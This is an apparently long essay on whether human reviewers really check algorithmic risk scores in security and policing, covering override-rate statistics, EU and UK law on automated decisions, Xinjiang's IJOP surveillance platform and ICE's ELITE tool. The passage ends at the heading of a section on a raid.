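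Training helps, depending on what it teaches. The EDPS cites research in which seeing a system fail during training reduced automation bias, and recommends showing reviewers cases where the advice was wrong. In a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of professional experience.

None of these experiments varied only the reviewers' authority to override. Hotline staff overrode about a third of mandatory labels even though they needed approval to do so, so a modest barrier does not stop reviewers from disagreeing. But reviewers can use their authority badly, and it helps an agency only if they know something the system does not. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which only some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out relevant facts that the algorithm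 lacked.

The four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS adopts therefore look necessary, but no experiment has shown that together they are sufficient. The Joint Research Centre's result suggests that "fitting intentions" is the hardest condition to meet, because training cannot correct reviewers' intentions if the agency's own incentives work against them. Human review can correct errors, as its defenders say, but Green is right that rule-makers cannot assume it will. An agency that relies on reviewers should have to show that they catch mistakes in its own work.

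### What an override rate hides

Agencies often cite the override rate as proof that human reviewers correct AI advice. According to an audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Spanish police followed the recommendation of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. An override rate of 5% can mean either that the system is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive.

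Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *g* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. The override rate is then

*r* = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*g*.

An agency that knows only *r* has one equation with three unknowns. For example, three very different hypothetical reviews of 1,000 outputs each can all produce 50 overrides, or 5%.

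| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 400 | 50 | 0 | 350 |
| Mediocre system, random overrides | 200 | 10 | 40 | 230 |

Reviewers who override the AI at random make the results worse, because they introduce more errors than they fix. A high override rate is also not good evidence of careful review, since indiscriminate distrust can produce it too.

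To separate these cases, an agency could mix files with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary work. Files with wrong outputs give an estimate of *h*, and files with correct outputs give *g*. The agency can then work out the system's error rate:

*e* = (*r* − *g*) / (*h* − *g*).

The careful reviewer catches every planted error, so the formula gives an error rate of 5%. The inattentive reviewer catches 12.5% of them, which gives 40%. When overrides are random, *h* and *g* are equal and the formula cannot estimate the error rate, because the overrides contain no information about the system.

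Airports already test X-ray screeners with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. It adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. This only tests for missed threats, so an agency worried about false positives would also need invented files that give harmless people high scores, and would have to withdraw them before anyone acted on them. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots an absurd file may still miss a plausible one. Tests also tend to make people more alert, so the results may not hold once the tests stop.

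The other measurement records the reviewer's judgement before showing the advice, which the EDPS suggests for work that is not urgent. If a reviewer agrees with the system in 94 of 100 cases before seeing its output and in 95 afterwards, the low override rate mostly reflects conclusions the reviewer had already reached independently. If agreement rises from 70 to 95 cases, the reviewer has switched to the system's answer in 25 of the 30 cases where they first disagreed. That may be an improvement if the system is better than the reviewer, so someone who has not seen the score should examine those 25 files independently.

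A reviewer who agrees with the system before seeing its advice may still share its mistake. If both associate a dialect with danger, they will agree before and after the advice appears, and both will be wrong. To find such errors, an agency has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases, including those on which everyone agreed. This is often difficult in security work because the decision removes the evidence. For example, after officers turn a traveller away at the border, nobody can observe what she would have done in the country.

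## European law on when a score counts as a decision

Experiments show that reviewers often follow a system's advice. When a reviewer does so almost every time, who made the decision is a legal question that experiments can't settle. The answer matters in the European Union (EU) because people there have stronger rights against automated decisions than against human ones. The leading judgment concerns a consumer loan, but its reasoning could extend to security work, where one organisation also commonly calculates a score and another acts on it.

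### The credit score in the SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the EU's highest court whether producing the score counted as a decision.

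The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It protects people from decisions based "solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

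The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated profiling. It also met the third condition, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The judges concluded that where the recipient of a score "draws strongly" on it, calculating the score is itself the decision.

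The judges reasoned mainly that a narrower reading of Article 22 would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Organisations could then avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another act on it. The judges also read the article as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it, so SCHUFA needed to fall under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

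A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. The same software could therefore count as making decisions for one customer and supporting them for another, and its supplier might not know which. This is awkward for suppliers, but it fits the evidence that human review also depends more on how people use a system than on the system itself.

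The finding about refusals is weaker evidence of reliance on the scores than it looks. Loan officers could have refused mostly the same people without seeing their scores, and a low override rate is ambiguous for the same reason. The judges did not have to resolve this question because they took the Wiesbaden court's account of the facts as given.

### What an explanation must contain

In the next important case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

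A court-appointed expert thought that CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check her own. The Court of Justice of the EU instead held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation must still explain its system even if the system is complicated.

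The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might write to an applicant: "You scored 58 and the operator requires 65. With two more years at your current address, you would have scored 67." If the agency had the wrong moving date, the applicant could see that the mistake mattered, but not whether length of residence is a good predictor of unpaid bills.

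If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would put trade secrets at risk.

These duties are harder to apply to a border search than to a phone contract, because a smuggler who learned that a one-way ticket had raised his score would buy a return ticket next time. But an innocent traveller has good reason to want the same information, especially if the airline recorded her booking incorrectly. Giving the details to a court or regulator is one way to protect both interests, but it only helps if someone with the right to complain knows that a score exists.

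### Police work under a separate directive

Most police use of personal data falls under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR. The directive covers authorities working to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes, or to carry out criminal penalties. The GDPR normally still applies to an asylum office deciding whether someone needs protection, even if the office works closely with the police.

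Article 11 of the Directive requires each member state to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises with appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A contract or the person's consent does not create an exception, which makes sense because a suspect cannot freely agree to a police score. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinion, whether or not a human took the final decision.

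The SCHUFA ruling interprets the GDPR, so applying it to Article 11 of the Directive is an inference. The inference is fairly strong because the key wording is almost the same and police could have one unit score people and an officer make the arrests, just as SCHUFA produced scores and banks decided on loans. The right to an explanation is less likely to carry over. CK's case depended on the right to learn about the "logic involved" in automated decisions, which the Directive leaves out of its list of what people may learn about their data. Member states may also restrict access further to protect investigations. A recital mentions an explanation as a safeguard, but recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create rights on their own.

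A police score can therefore count as a decision even if the person it concerns never learns how it was produced, or that it exists. Where a state restricts direct access, the Directive lets people exercise their rights through the supervisory authority, which checks the data for them.

### What the AI Act bans and what it only regulates

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, instead classifies systems mainly by their intended use, so a police force cannot avoid its rules just by having an officer approve each output. Those rules range from an outright ban on some police uses to almost no duties for others.

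Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. Examples in the accompanying recital include nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The recital bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have done. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Nor does it cover predictions that don't involve profiling people, such as a customs tool that uses known trafficking routes to find drugs.

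Annex III lists other uses in policing, migration and asylum that are legal but "high-risk", which means that suppliers and users have extra duties. In policing, they include assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending where this is not based solely on profiling, assessing the risk of becoming a victim of crime, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during investigations. In migration and asylum, they include assessing the security risk posed by someone entering the country and helping officials to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.

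Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. A supplier can claim the exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. However, a system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, and the Act uses the GDPR's broad definition of profiling. Without this limit, the exemption could have covered most decision support, since nearly every supplier of a scoring tool says that it only prepares a human decision. Software that scores asylum applicants could not qualify for the exemption, though software that translates their interviews might.

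Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These provisions cover most of the conditions for effective review identified earlier. However, neither sets a minimum time per case, so an agency could buy a well-designed system and train its reviewers but give them only 12 seconds for each file.

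Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in street footage against a database, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16% of false matches (0.4 × 0.4), but if the second reviewer follows the first, the figure remains 40%. EU or national law may set this requirement aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Those fields cover most of the cases in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

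Under Article 2(3), the Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A private contractor working for an intelligence service can therefore be exempt. If police later use the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. An outsider may find it difficult to check which purpose applies, because a claim of national security often comes with secrecy about the system.

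### An invented burglary tool

A police force in an invented EU city buys software that gives each of its 300,000 adult residents a burglary score from 0 to 100. The software uses age, address, debts, type of car and number of children. Officers visit the 200 people with the highest scores, after a sergeant has looked at each name.

The ban covers this use. The sergeant's review makes no difference, because "solely" refers to what the risk assessment is based on, not who acts on it. The force also cannot rely on the exception for supporting a human assessment, because before the software ran, nobody had used facts to assess whether these residents were involved in a burglary.

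The supplier then adds past convictions to the inputs and argues that the score no longer rests solely on profiling. This argument is harder to judge, because using a computer to predict someone's behaviour from their convictions is still profiling under the GDPR's definition. But Annex III lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" from profiling, so the legislators clearly meant some of them to remain legal. For the police, one of the Act's most important uncertainties is how much independent evidence takes a tool out of the ban. If a single old conviction were enough, suppliers could easily avoid the ban, at least for people with a record.

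Detectives later find that the same van was parked near three burglaries and that 12 people had keys to it. They examine each person's access to the van, then use the software to rank the 12 by comparing their phone locations with the times of the burglaries. The exception plausibly applies here, because the detectives' suspicion already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crimes. The tool is still high-risk, since it profiles people during an investigation. The supplier cannot use the exemption for preparatory tasks, even if detectives use the ranking only to decide whose file to read first.

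Suppose the detectives almost always arrest whoever comes top. The AI Act does not specify whether the ranking has then become the decision. A lawyer would rely on Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive and argue from the SCHUFA ruling that the detectives draw so strongly on the ranking that it determines the arrest. The force could answer with records showing that detectives checked alibis first and let some of the top-ranked people go without arresting them. Without such records, it would have little more than signed arrest forms to support its claim that humans decide.

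Finally, the domestic intelligence service buys its own copy to look for foreign spies. As long as it uses the copy exclusively for national security, neither the AI Act's ban nor its duties for high-risk systems apply. The Act would not stop the service from scoring all 300,000 residents from their addresses and debts, but national law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still limit it.

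### What applies now

In 2026 the EU delayed much of the AI Act before it took effect. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the digital legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the AI part to 29 June. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates.

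| Rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including human oversight | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Applies through national laws |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies, with changes under negotiation |

The AI Act's duties on human oversight would therefore not apply to the ranking of the 12 people with van keys until December 2027. They could apply even later to tools already in use, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply.

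In a separate part of the Omnibus, the Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may take them only in certain cases. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this would move away from a general ban. The proposal does change the tone, but it keeps the same three exceptions. The more practical change is that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

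In March, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the Council of the EU's first draft, which appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The revised draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its recital on Article 22 keeps the looser approach to contracts, provided an organisation chooses the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This would matter far more to banks and phone companies than to security agencies, which mostly rely on laws rather than contracts. The draft leaves changes to the Law Enforcement Directive for later.

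The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with Parliament can begin once Parliament has settled its own position. Neither White nor the Society for Computers & Law lists Article 22 among the main points of the Council's position, so the May draft is only a rough guide to the governments' position on it. Until a new law takes effect, the present Article 22 applies as the Court of Justice interpreted it.

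### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in 2025 Parliament rewrote the regulation's rules on automated decisions. Under Article 22A of the UK version, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

*Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains how the ICO applies this test to hiring. A person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without seriously considering whether it is right does not meet the test. Human work on the system's design does not count either, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. By this reasoning, the police officers who choose the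 threshold for travellers' scores are not reviewing any individual traveller by doing so.

Most employers the ICO dealt with thought their recruitment software only supported decisions. They asked hiring managers to look at candidates' scores and select people by hand. But the ICO found evidence that, in practice, the software was making solely automated decisions, especially about candidates with low scores. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but she concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager enters them herself.

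The workload helps explain why nobody reads the red files as carefully as the green ones. If the software marks 50 of 1,000 candidates green and 800 red, reading the green files for five minutes each takes about four hours. Reading the red files just as carefully would take another 67 hours, mostly to confirm rejections, and the software saves the employer money because nobody does that work.

The ICO does not say how many employers it means by "most", and its findings come from recruitment, where the pressures differ from those in a security agency. It also cites a survey of 1,000 human resources professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely, though this is a company's own survey of self-reported practice. The main finding is still useful for security work because it shows that one process can include human decisions for some people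 and automated decisions for others. If police carefully examine everyone with a high threat score but only glance at the cases of people rated as needing little protection, the average review time across all cases will hide the automated refusals.

A decision that fails the British test is less restricted than one that falls under Article 22 in the EU. The ICO tells employers they may either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or automate it and apply the legal safeguards, including a way to contest the decision. In the EU, an organisation must first qualify for one of the three exceptions before it can automate the decision.

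The British test depends on what the reviewer did, while the SCHUFA test depends on how much weight the score had. The red candidates' rejections would probably count as automated under both. The results could differ for a reviewer who studies every file for an hour, gives the score heavy weight and agrees with it 98% of the time. The ICO would see meaningful involvement, but a court following SCHUFA might still conclude that the score played the determining role. The US government's "principal basis" test for AI is closer to SCHUFA because it concerns how far a decision rests on a system's output.

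### Vague tests and fixed ones

An official could read all these laws and still not know whether a planned procedure is legal, because terms such as "solely", "draws strongly", "materially influencing" and "meaningful" have no numerical thresholds. Suppose police search 60% of the people a system flags and 5% of those it does not. Being flagged makes a search 12 times as likely, yet officers decline to search 40% of the flagged people. The SCHUFA ruling does not clearly settle whether these officers draw strongly on the flag, because the banks in that case followed low scores almost every time. Participants at an ICO round table said they needed clear guidance on what counts as meaningful involvement, and the regulator responded with draft guidance.

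Vagueness also harms the people affected, because an agency's lawyers can interpret an uncertain term in the agency's favour for years before anyone brings a case. Even OQ, who knew that a lender had turned her down and which company had scored her, waited from her complaint in October 2018 until December 2023 for the Court of Justice's ruling.

Fixed tests would be easier to apply but easier to evade. If the law required reviewers to override 5% of outputs, an agency could meet the target with random overrides. A minimum of two minutes per file would stop the fastest rubber-stamping, but a reviewer can leave a file open for two minutes without reading it. The manager in the ICO's case study had been trained to review every candidate, so her rejections would have met a rule that required only training and a human click. Similarly, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly because a narrow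 reading would have let companies escape the law by dividing the work.

The case for flexible tests is stronger, on balance, as long as somebody can examine what reviewers do. The ICO could tell that the employers' labels were misleading because it obtained evidence of how managers handled low scores. A person on a list the police keep secret has no such evidence. In security work, flexible tests therefore need fixed duties to record the reviewer's judgement before seeing the score, the time spent on each file, and the outcomes for people with high and low scores separately. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but a log of what the software did won't by itself show what the reviewer would have decided unaided.

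## The Xinjiang police platform that sorts a population by suspicion

European law treats human intervention as a protection because a person can find that the system is wrong. Officials in Xinjiang, home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, also examined people individually after software flagged them, but in one week of 2017 about two-thirds of those people were taken into custody.

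The software was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combines data on residents and sends officers to investigate those it marks as suspicious. The state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation supplied it through a subsidiary. Police used it in the "Strike Hard" campaign, which the government began in 2014 and describes as a fight against terrorism, separatism and religious extremism.

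### Taking the police app apart

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the most detailed account of how the platform worked. The campaign group obtained a copy of the app that officers used to communicate with the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered the app to see what data and instructions it contained.

The researchers recreated many of the app's screens and read the source code behind others. They had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could see the questions officers had to answer but not the answers or any real alerts. They learned little about how the central system chose whom to investigate, and they couldn't determine how often each kind of alert occurred or what officers did about it. They examined only one version of the app, from November 2017.

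A government with enough data and enough officers can sort a population without sophisticated AI. Much of the platform seemed to follow simple rules, such as "if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, investigate", though Human Rights Watch could not establish how much the central system also used more advanced analysis. The clearest use of AI was face recognition, in some of the cameras and in the app.

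### From a meter reading to a police visit

The platform took in data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also drew on electricity use, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards. At some checkpoints, "data doors" secretly logged the phones of people walking through. Officials on home visits added details such as height, blood type, religion and political affiliation. The platform linked this information to each person's identity card number, whereas area-based targeting, as in US immigration raids, starts from a neighbourhood.

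In some situations, officials also had to say whether a person belonged to one of 36 "person types". A few sound like ordinary police concerns, such as people who know how to make explosives. Others were unofficial imams, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", and people who seldom used their front door. The app also listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and Skype. Giving up a smartphone was suspicious too, so residents could not escape suspicion simply by avoiding the listed software.

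The platform then sent officers on "investigative missions". If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, an officer received the dates and the meter reading and went to ask why. The officer chose an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, no explanation, or something else. The officer also reported whether the police should investigate in depth, and why. Other missions concerned phones that had gone "off-grid" and people who had stayed abroad "too long".

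Nominally, this is decision support, since the officer hears an explanation that the meter could not supply and can close the case. Officers at checkpoints had less to decide. When the platform matched a passer-by to its lists, the source code provided for three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. An instruction to arrest leaves the officer no judgement to make, although another official may have made one earlier.

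### How ordinary life became evidence

The app's rules treated an unusual pattern as a clue, whatever its cause, and most of the listed behaviours had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. A secret party document, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), records 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times in less than two years. It carries a handwritten request for local party secretaries to arrange examinations.

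The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) describes 75 signs of religious extremism that local authorities reportedly distributed from December 2014, including suddenly giving up alcohol and tobacco. A 2017 regional regulation then prohibited 15 "primary expressions of extremification", including irregular beards and refusing radio and television. OHCHR found that many such signs may simply be personal choices in practising Islam. The European ban on predicting crime solely from profiling is aimed at this kind of inference from a person's traits to the danger they pose.

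The app also told officers to investigate relatives of people who had left the country three days earlier, could not be reached, or had opened a new phone account. If one adult in 100 opens an account in a given month and each has eight close adult relatives, the phone-account rule alone can lead to investigations of up to eight more adults in every 100, though they did nothing to trigger it.

### One week in June 2017

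A later bulletin in the same series, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), gives the results of such flags in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June. It is part of the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) released in 2019.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
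|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |
| Total | 24,412 | 100% |

The last group is what remains after subtracting the others, assuming the categories don't overlap. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the same totals. In the English translation, the prefectures' own figures for people flagged add up to 200 more, which is too few to change the shares much.

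Officials could not detain 5,508 people, but had not cleared them. According to the bulletin, some had moved away, some had died and other people were using their documents, and public officials and students were "difficult to handle". Officials took 87% of the remaining 18,904 people into custody and put another 11% under surveillance. At most 2% faced no measure.

Officials confirmed nearly every flag, but probably not because the platform was good at finding people who planned violence. The low override rate alone can't rule out that explanation, but for each person officials detained on criminal grounds, they sent 22 to education and training. The government itself says that this was for "minor" cases and that serious acts went to the criminal courts.

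The Autonomous Regional Party Committee complained that checks were mediocre, not that officials were confirming too many flags, and it called people who were hard to check "risks within risks". Prefectures were to choose a measure according to the weight of a person's tags. They were also to enter anyone they found unreliable into the platform so that its sensors would alert officials to them, which turned an official's doubt into new data against the same person. Public officials had the clearest way out, since they could settle the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee if no problem was found under the rules.

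### The people on the Aksu list

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, dated around late 2018, gives short reasons for detaining more than 2,000 people. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) reports that when the group checked the list, Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives, two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official blacklist, and two outside experts judged it authentic. The list contains only detainees, so it can't show how many flagged people officials let go.

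The entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T gives "links to sensitive countries" as the reason for her detention. She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the list records their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch called the number, Ms T's sister answered. Officials detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They detained a woman for going to Kashgar once and staying one night in Hotan, both in 2013.

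Terrorism or extremism appears as the reason for about 10% of the people, just over 200. None of those entries includes an allegation that the person committed, supported or plotted violence. About four in five concern a connection to someone else who had downloaded or shared forbidden material or was in detention.

### Why the officers were no safeguard

An officer who checked Ms T's record carefully would have found it correct, since the calls took place and the number was foreign. More time, better training or a second reviewer would also have confirmed the flag. Checking could only correct factual errors, because under existing policy such calls could justify detention.

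Officers also had reasons not to disagree with the platform. The app scored them on their tasks, and as part of the campaign the authorities detained officials they thought disloyal. Where there were local arrest quotas, an officer who cleared one person would have to find another. One official told Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 that such quotas had led them to pick up drunkards, "people who are lazy" and people who argued with their neighbours, and accuse them of extremism.

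The same official said that reviews later became superficial, and that officers had more tasks than they could do properly. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and when he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. These careless reviews protected people, because a suspicious finding could lead to detention, although careless review usually lets a system's mistakes through. This is one anonymous account, and the official was unsure whether conscience or tiredness explained the change.

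Human Rights Watch found that courts and prosecutors, which could have corrected the officers, did not appear to be involved. Detainees had no access to lawyers and no trial where they could contest the allegations.

### When a correct flag does the harm

The Aksu list also includes someone whom officials detained after another person used their lost identity card. Better data could have prevented that error. But it was true that the man listed as having studied the Quran had done so, and better data would only have led the police to more people like him.

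Suppose that 1,000 of a town's 10,000 adults study the Quran without state permission, that software flags only people who do, and that police detain everyone it flags. A system that recognises 60% of them leads to 600 detentions, and one that recognises 99% leads to 990, so the more accurate system harms 390 more people. Neither produces false positives, so a reviewer who never overrides the software makes no mistakes.

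The Chinese authorities said they were targeting criminals "with precision". If hardly any of the 1,000 people are violent, almost every flag is an error by that standard. But a government that regards the religious practice itself as the threat has no use for a better predictor of violence. Xinjiang's rules prohibited irregular beards whether or not the men who wore them were dangerous.

Most of the app's rules were neutral on paper, which makes it less obvious that they singled out a community. Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list is Uyghur, although about 20% of the area's residents are not. If detention had been unrelated to ethnicity, about 400 of the 2,000 names would have belonged to other groups. Part of the gap may come from the criteria, because Quran study and relatives in Turkey are much more common among Uyghurs than among Han Chinese. Rules based on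 such traits can select people by ethnicity without mentioning it, and the effect on detainees is much the same.

### The government's account and the UN assessment

The Chinese government presents the campaign as a lawful response to terrorism. It says that separatists, terrorists and extremists launched thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016 and that none has occurred since. It describes the centres as "schools by nature" that people could leave at any time, and says they closed in 2019. China's embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation*.

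The denial is hard to accept. A specialist in classified Chinese documents told ICIJ that the cables matched every official template he had seen. OHCHR judged a number of the leaked Xinjiang documents highly likely to be authentic, but did not use any of them as the only source for a finding.

The government's figures on attacks are difficult to check because it controls information about violence in the region. Even if the attacks did stop, mass detention could have stopped them without identifying any attackers. The government also says it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019, but four prefectures sent more people than that to education and training in that one week of June 2017.

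OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of the region, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in its facilities. None of those held in the centres could leave or had a lawyer, and most were held for between two and 18 months. OHCHR concluded that the centres deprived people of their liberty. It also noted that referrals began in April 2017, but regional law did not explicitly authorise the centres until October 2018. Overall, it found that serious human rights violations had taken place and that China may have committed crimes against humanity, as reported in Security Management's *UN Investigation Finds China Committed 'Serious Human Rights Violations' in Xinjiang*.

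The assessment adds little independent evidence about the platform itself, because it draws on the same bulletins and on the 2019 study of the app. Its interviews are independent, however, and support the main point about detention. Former detainees told OHCHR that officials had sent them to centres for travelling or downloading WhatsApp, or had told them only that they were on a list or that there was a quota to fill.

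### Whether the platform still operates

The government's statement that the centres closed does not cover the platform, which by then had other uses. According to Human Rights Watch, documents from 2018 and 2019 show officials using it to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan, they also used it to choose "politically reliable" people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. A January 2020 procurement document shows that the same company built an IJOP system in Yinchuan, Ningxia, for about $43 million.

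These records end in early 2020, so they don't show whether the Xinjiang platform was still running in 2025 or 2026. It is plausible that it was, because officials who relied on it for hiring, welfare and labour transfers would have found it awkward to switch off. Recent procurement notices or a newer copy of the app would be much better evidence.

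## The ELITE tool and neighbourhood immigration raids in the United States

Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE) is a tool that Palantir, the maker of the Maven system, built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Officers can use its map to find an area where many possible targets seem to live, then go there and stop people they meet, whereas police software in Xinjiang flagged individuals for officers to find. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, has exempted ELITE from the US government's safeguards for consequential uses of AI. One reason it gives is that officers check the tool's output before they act.

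### What officers see

The most detailed account of the tool is 404 Media's *ELITE*, a January 2026 article based on an ICE user guide and court testimony. The tool marks people ICE may want to detain with pins on a map. Officers can filter them by categories such as "Location" and "Criminality", then select people one at a time or draw a shape to see everyone inside it. They can also look up as many as 50 people at once by name, date of birth or immigration file number.

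Selecting a person opens a dossier with a photograph, identifying details and an address. According to 404 Media, ELITE shows where the address came from and gives it a confidence score out of 100, based on the source and how recent the information is. Two example scores in the guide are 98.95 and 77.25. The sources include both the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the agency that handles immigration applications, as well as "CLEAR", which is probably the commercial Thomson Reuters database of that name.

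The score estimates whether an address is current. It does not indicate whether the person is dangerous or whether ICE may deport them. A naturalised citizen who has just given a government agency her new address could score close to 100.

On paper, ELITE is a decision-support tool. The guide leaves legal status for officers to check and tells them to "do your due diligence on each target to confirm removability prior to action". It also restricts the "Special Operations" filters, which select groups that ICE's leaders have chosen for action. Officers should consult the leadership about when to use them. Supervisors approve selections before officers go out to make arrests.

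### The raid in Woodburn

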